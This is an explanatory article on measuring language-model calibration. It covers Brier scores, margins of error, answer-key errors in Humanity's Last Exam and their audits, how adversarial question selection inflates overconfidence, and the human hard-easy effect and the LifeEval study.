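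Models A and B from the opening section, which each got 30 of 100 answers right, illustrate the two parts. Model A, with 30% confidence every time, has a calibration error of zero and a refinement of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so its Brier score is 0.21. Model B, with 99% confidence on every right answer and 90% on every wrong one, has a refinement of zero and a squared calibration error of 0.3 × 0.01² + 0.7 × 0.9², so its Brier score is 0.567. Model A scores better, but replacing its 30% with another number could not improve its score, while replacing model B's 99% with 100% and its 90% with 0% would lower model B's score to zero.

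A Brier score also needs a baseline. A model that always states its overall accuracy a scores a(1 − a), which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy but only 0.074 at 8%. A low Brier score on a very hard test can therefore come from uniformly low confidence, and scores from tests of different difficulty are not directly comparable. A score below a(1 − a) is more informative because it requires confidence that varies usefully from answer to answer. The model in the example with 400 answers scores worse than its baseline. If its confidence is the same for all the answers in each bin, its Brier score is 0.075 + 0.2275, or about 0.30, while stating 47.5% every time would have scored about 0.25. Its confidence does rise with accuracy, which lowers the score, but its overconfidence raises the score by more.

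If o1 had stated 93% confidence in every HLE answer, its Brier score would have been about 0.80, more than ten times the 0.074 it would have scored by stating 8% each time.

### Margins of error

The bootstrap is a common way to put a margin of error on the calibration error. It treats the test's answers as a stand-in for all the answers the model might have given to similar questions. A computer draws 2,500 answers at random from the original 2,500, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each answer keeps its confidence and mark. The computer sorts the new set, divides it into bins and calculates the calibration error again. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. The *Uncertainty Calibration Library*, a free Python package on PyPI, can calculate such intervals.

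For very overconfident models on a test as large as HLE, the margin is small. When confidence is nearly constant, the calibration error is close to mean confidence minus accuracy, and most of the uncertainty comes from the accuracy. With 2,500 questions and 20% accuracy, the 95% margin on accuracy is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 2,500), or about 1.6 points either way. A difference of 1 or 2 points between two models could easily come from the choice of questions, but a difference of 20 points is far too large for that. Two models that answered the same questions are better compared by drawing the same questions for both in each repetition and calculating the difference between their calibration errors. This removes the variation from drawing an easier or harder set.

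The ordinary bootstrap can be misleading for well-calibrated models because resampling the answers adds a second round of noise. A perfectly calibrated model with 50% confidence in every answer has a true error of zero, but with bins of 100 answers, chance raises its measured error to about 5 points. Resampling adds about as much noise again, which raises the error in the resampled sets to about √(5² + 5²), or 7 points. The whole interval may then lie above the true value. Because the uncorrected error is never negative, an interval that excludes zero is almost no evidence that the model is miscalibrated.

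Simulation is a better way to answer that question. In each simulation, the computer marks each answer right with a probability equal to the model's stated confidence, so an answer given with 70% confidence counts as right in about 70% of the simulations. The resulting calibration errors show the range that a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would get. If the measured error is larger than 95% of the simulated ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

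Calibration plots also need margins of error. Han and colleagues used ten bins of equal width and added error bars of 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy in a bin and n is its number of answers. At 50% accuracy, the bar extends almost 10 points either way for a bin with 100 answers and 18 points for a bin with 30, the smallest number they plotted for GSM8K. This approximation fails near 0% and 100%. If none of 30 answers is right, the bar has zero length, although a true accuracy of 9% would still produce that result about once in 17 tries. On very hard tests, where many bins have few right answers, an interval designed for small counts, such as the Wilson interval, is safer.

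None of these methods detects errors in the marking. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a benchmark's ambiguous questions and wrong recorded answers can appear as calibration error in the model. Every set redrawn for the bootstrap uses the same recorded answers, so the interval can be narrow even when the estimated calibration error is wrong.

### Calibration error and hallucination

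HLE's organisers describe high calibration error as indicative of hallucination, the habit of producing plausible falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, objected that calibration error is not a proper measure of it, and gave two counterexamples:

- A model gives a wrong answer to every question and states 0% confidence each time. It hallucinates 100% of the time, but its calibration error is zero.
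- A model gives a right answer to every question and states 0% confidence each time. It never hallucinates, but its calibration error is 100%.

Both examples follow directly from the formula, and a realistic version of the first can occur on hard tests. A model with 8% accuracy that states 8% confidence every time has a calibration error of about 3 points, all of it due to chance, even though 92% of its answers are wrong. Kalai and colleagues accept that confidence estimates given after an answer can be useful, but argue that in many applications it would be better to withhold low-confidence answers, particularly from users who ignore the warnings.

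Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from the accuracy of its answers. It does not measure how often the model is wrong or whether it should have answered. It can still be part of the evidence about confident falsehoods if it is reported with accuracy and mean confidence. For example, o1 had 8.0% accuracy and a mean confidence of 93%, so it must have given many wrong answers with high confidence. The calibration error alone would not show this, because a large error can also come from underconfidence.

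Kalai and colleagues proposed adding a confidence target, t, to the instructions of existing tests to discourage guessing. The model should answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A model whose confidence matches its chance of being right should therefore answer when that confidence is above the target and abstain otherwise.

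This scoring tests whether a model acts on its uncertainty, without asking it to write a percentage. A single target tests this at only one confidence level, so a fuller test repeats the questions with several targets and compares the rates of right and wrong answers at each. The ordinary accuracy score on HLE, by contrast, gives no credit for abstaining, so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

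## Why calibration becomes hard to measure as scores approach the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Saturation affects calibration as well as accuracy. Han and colleagues tested the same OpenAI models on GSM8K, a set of simple arithmetic problems, and HLE, using the same prompt and judge.

| | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K calibration error | HLE accuracy | HLE calibration error |
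|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.4% | 4 | 8.0% | 83 |
| o3-mini | 96.2% | 4 | 13.4% | 80 |
| o4-mini | 96.9% | 3 | 18.1% | 57 |

All three models look well calibrated on GSM8K, with almost no difference between them, but on HLE they are all far too confident, and o4-mini's calibration error is 26 points lower than o1's.

The calibration errors on GSM8K are small because the models made few mistakes. o1 and o3-mini stated 100% confidence in nearly every answer, so their calibration errors were close to the share of questions they got wrong, 3.6% and 3.8%. Automatically adding 100% confidence to every answer would have given about the same calibration errors.

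Differences this small are also hard to tell from chance. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 96.5% has a 95% margin of about 1.1 points either way, which is wider than the spread between the three models. Han and colleagues had narrower margins because they used GSM8K's larger training set. But errors reported as 3 and 4 can be nearly equal before rounding, and the noise floor is almost 2 points at this accuracy.

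### What an easy test can still reveal

A model's average overconfidence cannot exceed the share of questions it gets wrong. A model that gets 96% of a test right can be overconfident by at most 4 points on average, but underconfident by as much as 96. For a model that gets 8% right, the limits are 92 points of overconfidence and 8 of underconfidence. Easy tests are therefore useful for detecting underconfidence, which will hardly ever show up on very hard ones.

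Han and colleagues found o3's underconfidence this way. Its calibration error on GSM8K was 24 points, or 9 with the changed prompt. This suggests that its error on HLE was relatively low, at 34 points, partly because o3 states lower confidence in general.

Comparing the two tests also shows how much each model's confidence responds to difficulty. From GSM8K to HLE, o1's accuracy fell by 88 points and its mean confidence by 7, while o3's accuracy fell by 76 points and its mean confidence by 29. So o3 lowered its confidence much more than o1 did, but still by far less than its accuracy fell. Han and colleagues suggested adding tests of intermediate difficulty, which would show whether confidence falls steadily as questions get harder.

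On an easy test, the less informative model can even have the lower calibration error. Suppose two models each get 960 of 1,000 questions right. One states 100% confidence every time. The other states 100% on its right answers and 50% on its 40 wrong ones, so its confidence identifies every mistake. With bins of 100 answers, the first model has a calibration error of about 4 points. The second model's 40 wrong answers share the lowest bin with 60 right ones. That bin has a mean confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 60%, a gap of 20 points. The other bins have no gap, so the model's calibration error is √(0.1 × 20²), or 6.3 points. The Brier score ranks the models correctly, with 0.01 for the second and 0.04 for the first.

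Measuring discrimination instead does not solve the problem, because AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones and needs enough of both. If a model's true AUROC is 0.75 and it gets 35 of 1,000 questions wrong, the usual approximation gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.07. With only 5 wrong answers, the margin is about ±0.17, which is too wide to distinguish fairly informative confidence scores from ones close to chance.

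Scores are now at or near the ceiling on some benchmarks much harder than GSM8K. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. When a model gets every answer right, AUROC is undefined and the only possible miscalibration is underconfidence.

### Wrong keys among the remaining mistakes

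Some of the last few answers marked wrong on a test reflect errors in the answer key, where the recorded answer is wrong or the question's wording allows no single answer. GSM8K has some of these errors, and Han and colleagues attributed part of the models' shortfall from 100% to errors in the key or by the judge.

As models improve, answer-key errors account for a growing share of the answers marked wrong. If 3% of a test's questions have wrong keys and a model's answers never match those keys, the model can score at most 97%.

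| Accuracy on sound questions | Answers marked wrong | Share of those due to the key |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.6% | 4% |
| 60% | 41.8% | 7% |
| 90% | 12.7% | 24% |
| 97% | 5.9% | 51% |
| 100% | 3.0% | 100% |

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect in image recognition using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs that other researchers had since relabelled. By the newer labels, 11.1% of the original ones were wrong. The share rose to 28% among the images that one older classifier got wrong, and to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong. A wrongly labelled image was therefore about 12 times as likely as a correctly labelled one to defeat every classifier. Only 11% of the 1,892 images were correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no classifier recognised anything present,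 as one would expect of a truly hard image. Image classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels, so these percentages do not carry over to written exams, but wrong answer keys can build up in the same way among the exam questions that every model misses.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty members and graduate researchers review questions from six benchmarks. For three benchmarks based on existing exercises and exams, the reviewers examined questions on which the automatic grader had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. They attributed 148 of these 152 cases to faults in the question, the answer key or the grader, and only 4 to the model. In one case, the grader rejected P/(3√6) because the recorded answer was the equivalent √6P/18.

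The same team examined 202 physics questions from HLE. The experts removed flawed questions instead of repairing them, which left 116. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy, averaged over four attempts, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the whole gain came from the shorter list, since the model got about 96 questions right before the correction and about 91 after. The experts also reviewed only questions the model had failed, so any flawed question where its answer happened to match the key would have stayed in.

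CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter physics problems, gives firmer evidence. Ansari and colleagues repaired 29 of its questions and dropped only one. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy rose from 61.0% before the changes to 87.2% after them, with the same grader both times.

Changes of this size greatly affect measured calibration. A model with a mean confidence of 80% would look overconfident by about 33 percentage points on the original HLE physics questions, but by about 1 point on the questions that remained.

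Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also carry over into later benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that later benchmarks repeated unchanged reasoning errors from GSM8K and faulty keys from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

### How wrong keys change the calibration error

A model that is always right and always 100% confident will score 85% on a test where 15% of the answer keys are wrong. Its measured calibration error will be 15 points, apart from a little added by chance, even though it is perfectly calibrated. It could reduce that error only by becoming less confident in right answers. A second model that is also always right but states 85% confidence each time would have a measured error close to zero, although it is really underconfident by 15 points.

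If a share k of the answer keys is wrong, and the model never matches a wrong key, a true accuracy of t is measured as t(1 − k), so measured overconfidence rises by k × t. With 15% of the keys wrong, that adds 1.5 percentage points for a model with a true accuracy of 10% and 13.5 points for one with a true accuracy of 90%. A fixed set of wrong keys can therefore hide part of the improvement from one generation of models to the next, because the grader rejects more correct answers from better models.

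Ambiguous wording is a fairer test of calibration than an error in the answer key. When a question has two reasonable readings, a well-calibrated model should have lower confidence that its answer will match the key, because the ambiguity is in the text it was given. The model isn't given the key, so it has no way to lower its confidence when the key is wrong.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

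HLE is especially prone to answer-key errors because its questions take a long time to check. Its organisers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that develops AI for scientific research, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to compare the recorded answers with published literature, and judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading. It also released a smaller, vetted set of questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

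In reply, HLE's organisers estimated that experts disagree with the recorded answer on 15.4% of the whole test and on about 18% of questions in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed, so most of the difference from FutureHouse's 29% could come from the counting rule. Neither rule is clearly right, because a lone dissenter may be mistaken or, on a narrow specialist question, may be the only reviewer who knows the subject.

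Even the lower estimate matters for today's models. If all of the disputed 15.4% of questions had wrong answer keys, a perfect model would score about 85% on HLE. Those questions would account for about a sixth of the answers that the judge marked wrong for o1, which scored 8.0%, and about a third for the leaderboard's top model, which scored 54.8%. By the k × t rule, they would have added about 1.5 points to o1's overconfidence and about 10 points to the top model's.

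### HLE-Verified

Zhai and colleagues, at Alibaba and its Qwen team, which develops language models, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first judged each question, its recorded answer and its published explanation separately. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and a model compared their answers with the recorded ones. Internal experts then weighed this evidence and confirmed 668 questions as they stood.

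In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to questions that looked flawed but fixable, and models generated more. Internal experts then chose or combined these proposals to produce 1,143 revised questions. Repairs were not allowed to change what a question was meant to test. The remaining 689 questions, 28% of the test, are unresolved because settling them would need unusual assumptions, outside authorities or expertise that the team did not have.

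One revised medical question described a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements, and asked where the damage was. The recorded answer was the reticular formation, but the correct answer is the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nuclei. Another revision is more debatable. The question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each token, and it asked how often the second model should accept a drafted token if both models are the same. The recorded answer was slightly less than always, because different routines on a graphics chip round numbers differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is right in theory, but the original answer described something that can happen in practice.

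They then tested models on the original and corrected versions, using only questions without images and averaging accuracy over five runs.

| | Original accuracy | Corrected accuracy | Original calibration error | Corrected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 56 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 40 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 45 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 55 | 46 |
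| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 66 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 56 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 73 | 63 |

(The paper's text gives slightly different gains for some models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking also have identical original accuracies to two decimal places, both here and on the revised questions alone, which may be a copying error.)

Every model's calibration error fell by 7 to 10 points, about as much as its accuracy rose. Mean confidence over the full set hardly changed, so the errors fell because more of the models' answers were marked right. The order of the models also barely changed, which means the original test gave a reasonable comparison of them even though it overstated how badly calibrated each one was. All seven remained poorly calibrated after the corrections, with errors of 32 points or more.

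The changes were much larger on the questions whose wording or recorded answer Zhai and colleagues had revised. GPT-5.2's accuracy on these rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 50.2% and the error fell from 59 to 27. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 9.95 points on the full set and 38.04 on the revised questions, so those questions must make up about 26% of the set, and the other models' results give similar figures. Many of the 1,143 revisions must therefore have changed only the published explanation, which does not affect marking.

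#### How far to trust the corrections

Models took part in both stages of the checking, which could have biased the new keys towards answers that models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues treated the models' answers as supporting evidence, did not accept agreement among models as proof, and left the final decisions to experts. Even so, their procedure was more likely to find errors that had lowered the models' scores than errors that had raised them. A recorded answer could get a second look if several strong models all failed to match it, but a wrong answer that the models matched would not be flagged in this way.

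Accuracy on the original test ranges from 20% to 40% across the seven models, but on the revised questions it ranges only from 43% to 52% after correction. Grok 4.1 Fast gets 43% of the revised questions right and, by subtraction, only about 24% of the rest. This pattern fits the concern that the new keys followed a consensus among models. It could also arise if the new keys are correct, because checkers find a flaw most easily when several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, and even weaker models can solve those questions. Experts who had seen no model's output could solve a random sample of the revised questions to tell the two explanations apart.

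This pattern also makes the k × t rule less reliable, because the rule assumes that flawed questions are as hard as the others. If they were, the strongest models should gain most from corrections, but Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the seven on the original test, gained 7.8 points, while Grok 4.1 Fast, the least accurate, gained 9.1. The estimate that wrong answer keys lower the current leader's score by 10 points is therefore only rough.

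The Qwen team also had a possible conflict of interest, because its own models compete on the test it was correcting. The results show no sign that the corrections favored those models. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points of accuracy, a smaller gain than four of the other six models made, and it still had the second-highest calibration error.

The unresolved questions are a bigger problem because they stayed in the corrected full set and outnumber the revisions that affected marking. The second stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and Zhai and colleagues put questions from fields with less settled standards of proof in the unresolved set. The corrected calibration errors are still too high if many of the unresolved questions have wrong keys, but about right if most are sound but hard to verify. Scoring the models on only the 1,811 confirmed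 and revised questions would avoid relying on doubtful keys but leave out most of the humanities and engineering.

One result supports the repairs without relying on the new keys. On questions whose wording had been faulty, every model's mean confidence rose by about 2 to 11 points after the repair, so some of the missing or contradictory information had apparently been lowering it. Zhai and colleagues suggest using low confidence to find flawed questions. That could work for bad wording, but it cannot find a clear question with a wrong recorded answer, and wrong answers were the most common fault they found in the keys.

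### HLE-Rolling and the cost of replacing questions

HLE's organisers responded to the criticism with HLE-Rolling, a separate edition that they keep correcting. Scale Labs says the version of 17 September 2026 came from a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. The organisers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a private set. They want researchers to switch to HLE-Rolling once leading models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original test, the score above which errors in the test prevent further gains.

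Correcting answer keys and replacing easy questions affect measured calibration in opposite directions. Suppose the same model is tested throughout, and on the old version it scores 50% with a mean confidence of 80%, which makes it overconfident by 30 points. The organisers correct the keys for 10% of the questions. The judge had marked all of the model's answers to these questions wrong, and half now count as right, so accuracy rises to 55% and overconfidence falls to 25 points. The organisers then replace another 10% of the questions, which the model had always answered correctly with 95% confidence. On the new questions it is right 20% of the time and states 75% confidence. Accuracy falls to 47% and mean confidence to 78%, so overconfidence rises to 31 points, close to the original figure even though the test is different.

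Results on HLE-Rolling therefore cannot be compared directly with results on the original HLE. If a new model has a lower calibration error on the new version than an old model had on the old one, the difference could come from the model, the corrected answer keys or the new questions. HLE had already changed once, in April 2025, when the organisers removed errors that the public had reported and questions that were easy to answer with a web search, then settled on 2,500 questions. They moved the earlier leaderboard to a separate section, although they found that models scored similarly on both versions.

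Replacement also uses up the private set. The organisers keep those questions unpublished to check whether models do suspiciously better on the public ones, which may have leaked into training data. They can no longer use a question for this check once it moves into the public test.

Researchers can avoid some reruns by saving every model's original replies. If only the answer key changes, a model's old answers and confidence are still valid, and the answers just need to be marked again. If a question is reworded or added, the model has to be run again, which is impossible once the company has withdrawn the model. The safest way to compare results across two versions of a benchmark is to use only the questions worded the same in both and mark every model's answers against the corrected key.

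## How selecting hard questions can produce overconfidence

Choosing questions because models failed them can make a model look overconfident even if every answer in the answer key is right. This filter keeps the questions on which a model's confidence was misplaced and discards many on which it was justified. HLE and SimpleQA both filtered questions this way, but HLE's filter was much stricter.

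### The two filters

Before a contributor could submit a question to HLE, several leading models tried to answer it: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no images. A question with a short exact answer passed only if all the models got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed and went to human reviewers.

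The organisers also encouraged contributors to revise a question, for example by changing the number of answer options, if a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Prizes of $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500 gave contributors another reason to look for questions that models get wrong.

SimpleQA's question writers saw four replies from OpenAI models to each question they wrote. They kept the question if at least one reply was wrong, and otherwise had to write another. For most of the work, Wei and colleagues used GPT-4 models for all four replies. Towards the end, they used the weaker GPT-3.5 for one of the four, which let slightly easier questions through.

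The table shows how often a question would pass each filter if every model were equally likely to answer it correctly and the models made mistakes independently. Real models share many mistakes, so the figures only illustrate the difference between the two filters.

| Each model's chance of being right | Passes if all six are wrong (HLE) | Passes if at least one of four is wrong (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|
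| 10% | 53% | over 99% |
| 50% | 2% | 94% |
| 90% | almost never | 34% |

SimpleQA's rule mainly removes questions that models nearly always get right. HLE's rule for exact-answer questions removes almost all those that the screening models had a fair chance of answering correctly, so selection should affect calibration much more on HLE.

### A calibrated model on the questions it missed

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and another 100 with 50% confidence. It misses 10 of the first hundred and 50 of the second. A benchmark builder keeps only the 60 missed questions and runs the model on them again, and it states the same confidence as before. Its mean confidence is now (10 × 90 + 50 × 50) / 60, or about 57%. Its accuracy on this second run depends on why it missed the questions the first time.

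| Stated confidence | Questions kept | Right on the rerun if it repeats its mistakes | Right on the rerun if its mistakes were pure chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Both | 60 | 0 | 34 |

If the model repeats every mistake, it is overconfident by 57 percentage points on the new test, although it was perfectly calibrated on the original 200 questions. If its mistakes were pure chance, it would get 34 of the 60 questions right (57%) and be calibrated again.

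Real models fall in between. Suppose the model always repeats a share s of its mistakes, and its confidence matches its accuracy on the other kept questions. Its overconfidence is then s × 57 points, or about 45 points if s is 80%.

Selection can also hide good discrimination. On the original 200 questions, the model's AUROC is about 0.74 because the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right more often than those it gives with 50% confidence. If it repeats its mistakes on the new test, its accuracy is zero at both confidence levels, so its confidence appears uninformative.

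The same arithmetic applies when a different model takes the test, except that s is now the share of the first model's mistakes that the new model also makes. A calibrated model whose mistakes were unrelated to the first model's would still be calibrated on the 60 questions. In general, a calibrated model stays calibrated on a filtered test only if, at each level of confidence, it is right equally often on questions that passed the filter and questions that did not. Questions with wrong answer keys are an extreme case because nearly every model fails them every time, so they pass the filter easily.

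### How far models repeat and share mistakes

Humanity's Last Exam reports retesting the screening models on the finished benchmark. GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right and o1 got 8.0%, which the paper attributes to randomness in the models' output and lucky guesses. If o1's failures in the screening had been bad luck and its confidence justified, it would have got about 93% right, matching its mean stated confidence. Its mistakes were therefore mostly persistent. This doesn't show that the filter created o1's overconfidence, because o1 may have been just as overconfident on the questions the filter rejected.

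The number of rejected attempts gives a rough idea of how much the filter lowered accuracy. About 81% of attempts did not lead to a submission. (Contributors could revise a question and try again, so the attempts were not all different questions.) If all of the rejected attempts failed because at least one of the six models was right, the models' average accuracy over all attempts was at least 81/6, or about 14%, and could have been as high as 81% if the models tended to be right on the same questions. The four main screening models scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished test. Unless their confidence was also lower on the questions that passed, the filter raised their measured overconfidence by anywhere from several points to more than 70. The models' stated confidence on the rejected questions would narrow this range by allowing a comparison of calibration before and after the filter.

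Models that weren't used in the screening also did badly. DeepSeek R1, from early 2025, scored 8.5% on the questions without images. If the screening had caught only mistakes peculiar to the models used in it, R1 should have done much better than those models. GPT-5, released later in 2025, still got about three quarters of the test wrong.

Wei and colleagues ran a similar check on SimpleQA with Anthropic's Claude models, which were not used to choose its questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly, against 38.2% for GPT-4o, and the researchers concluded that the test was probably hard for frontier models in general. But Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined only 1%. Of the questions each model attempted, Claude answered 44.5% correctly and GPT-4o 38.0%. Claude probably declined the questions it found hardest, so neither comparison shows clearly how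 many mistakes the two models share.

As new models stop making the same mistakes as the models used to screen the questions, the overconfidence caused by selection shrinks, even if the new models are no better at judging their own answers. This could account for part of any fall in calibration error on HLE over time. Adding new questions because the latest models fail them would bring that overconfidence back.

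### The hard-easy effect in people

Psychologists met the same problem when they tested people's confidence in their general knowledge. People usually answered two-choice questions, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants, and stated a confidence between 50% (a guess) and 100%. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got less than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) describes how this hard-easy effect came to be widely seen as a main finding of calibration research, while its cause remained in dispute.

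Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attributed overconfidence to the choice of questions. They argued that people who don't know an answer infer it from cues, and that their confidence reflects how reliable those cues normally are. One cue to the size of a West German city was whether it had a team in the Bundesliga, the top football league. Among pairs of large cities where only one had a team, the city with the team was larger in 91% of cases. Someone who relies on this cue with 91% confidence will be calibrated on a random sample of these pairs. But a quiz writer who prefers surprising answers, such as that Rome is farther north than New York, which nearly everyone gets wrong, will pick many pairs from the other 9%, and the same person will then look overconfident.

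To test this, they gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. One set had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. The other covered all 300 possible pairs of 25 cities, drawn at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants. On the general-knowledge questions, mean confidence was 66.7% and accuracy 52.9%, so the students were overconfident by almost 14 points. On the city questions, mean confidence was 70.8% and accuracy 71.7%.

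Gigerenzer and colleagues then applied the filter from the worked example, picking 50 of the city questions that the students had found as hard as the general-knowledge ones. The students were overconfident again on this subset. Eighty students had answered each question, so luck had little influence on which questions looked hard, and the overconfidence came mainly from mistakes that many students shared.

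The students also estimated how many questions they had got right overall. On average, their estimates were only about one too low after the 50 general-knowledge questions and about nine too low after each set of 50 city questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues compare this to a wine expert whose friend likes testing him with untypical bottles. The expert can be fairly sure about each wine and still expect to be wrong more often than that confidence implies. HLE's prompt doesn't tell a model that the questions were chosen because other models had failed them. Adding this to the prompt would show whether a model can make a similar allowance.

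#### Is it selection or difficulty?

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the random city questions were also much easier, so the hard-easy effect alone could explain the result. Juslin and colleagues tested this objection by collecting results from 95 sets of selected questions and 35 sets of questions drawn at random from a defined population.

| | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
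|---|---|---|---|
| Selected questions | 73% | 64% | 9 points |
| Randomly drawn questions | 73% | 72% | 1 point |

Confidence was the same for selected and random questions, but selection lowered accuracy. When Juslin and colleagues compared hard sets with the same accuracy (65%), overconfidence was 10 points for the selected questions and 5 for the random ones. At that level of difficulty, selection seems to account for about half of the overconfidence on selected questions.

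Noise can account for some of the rest. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, examined the role of random error in judgments. If confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy, it will vary less than accuracy does from one set of questions to another, an effect known as regression to the mean. Suppose a person's mean confidence moves half as far from 75% as their accuracy does. On a set where they get 55% right, they will state 65% and be overconfident by 10 points. On a set where they get 95% right, they will state 85% and be underconfident by 10 points. Their average bias over the two sets is zero.

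The ends of the confidence scale have a similar effect. When people pick a number, they can only err downwards if they are certain and upwards if they are guessing. Another cause is that difficulty and overconfidence are both calculated from accuracy. If a person who would normally get 75% right happens to get 70%, the set looks harder and the person looks more overconfident. This effect is negligible for a benchmark the size of HLE, where luck changes accuracy by only a point or two. It can be large when researchers sort the questions by how often a model missed them and then measure overconfidence on the same answers.

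Juslin and colleagues corrected the results from their own laboratory's random question sets for the limits of the scale and for this arithmetic link. Before the corrections, overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. Afterwards it rose by 2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Harvey (1997) had argued instead that some overconfidence remained even with representative questions, and that those who called it a regression effect were using "regression" to mean something else.

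Two details of this debate don't carry over to HLE. The crossover falls at 75% partly because that is the midpoint of a scale running from 50% to 100%. And people choosing between two answers get half right by guessing, while a model that guesses at an open question is nearly always wrong.

### LifeEval

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study that looked for the hard-easy effect in 11 models, five classed as reasoning models and six as chat models. Across six sets of questions, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 points overall. But most models were underconfident on SciQ, a set of easy science questions.

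Whether a question is hard depends on the model. On 86 logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, GPT-4o got 36% right with a mean confidence of 86%, while o3 got 97% right with a mean confidence of 82%. They stated similar confidence, but GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 percentage points and o3 was underconfident by 15.

Sets such as SciQ and the LSAT puzzles differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so the team built LifeEval to vary only difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached, such as a man who has lived to at least 25. The model predicts the person's age at death and gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A narrower range makes the question harder, and the question states the range, so the model can take this into account.

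Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the true probability that any guess is correct. If a model guesses an age at death of 78, give or take 5 years, the researchers take each age from 73 to 83, multiply the chance of surviving to that age by the chance of dying at it, and add up the results. They measure a question's difficulty as 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess is correct. Nobody chose a question because a model had missed it, there are no wrong answer keys, and luck can't affect the scores because each guess is scored by its exact probability.

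On the hardest questions, which had a range of 1 year, the models' average stated probability was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. On the easiest, which had a range of 20 years, the average was 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. The hard-easy effect therefore appears in language models without any selection of questions.

Michael and colleagues used a regression coefficient to measure how much each model's overconfidence rises when difficulty rises by 1. A coefficient of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the chance of being right as questions get harder, while a coefficient of 1 means confidence hardly changes. The coefficient averaged 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models.

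The life tables are public, and some models seemed to recall them. The researchers had a Claude model check every answer for signs of this, then repeated the analysis without the answers that showed even weak signs.

| | Type | Coefficient, all answers | Coefficient, no sign of the tables | Answers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.053 | 0.053 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 0.092 | 0.080 | 35 |
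| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 0.180 | 0.177 | 692 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 0.189 | 0.412 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 0.327 | 0.264 | 483 |
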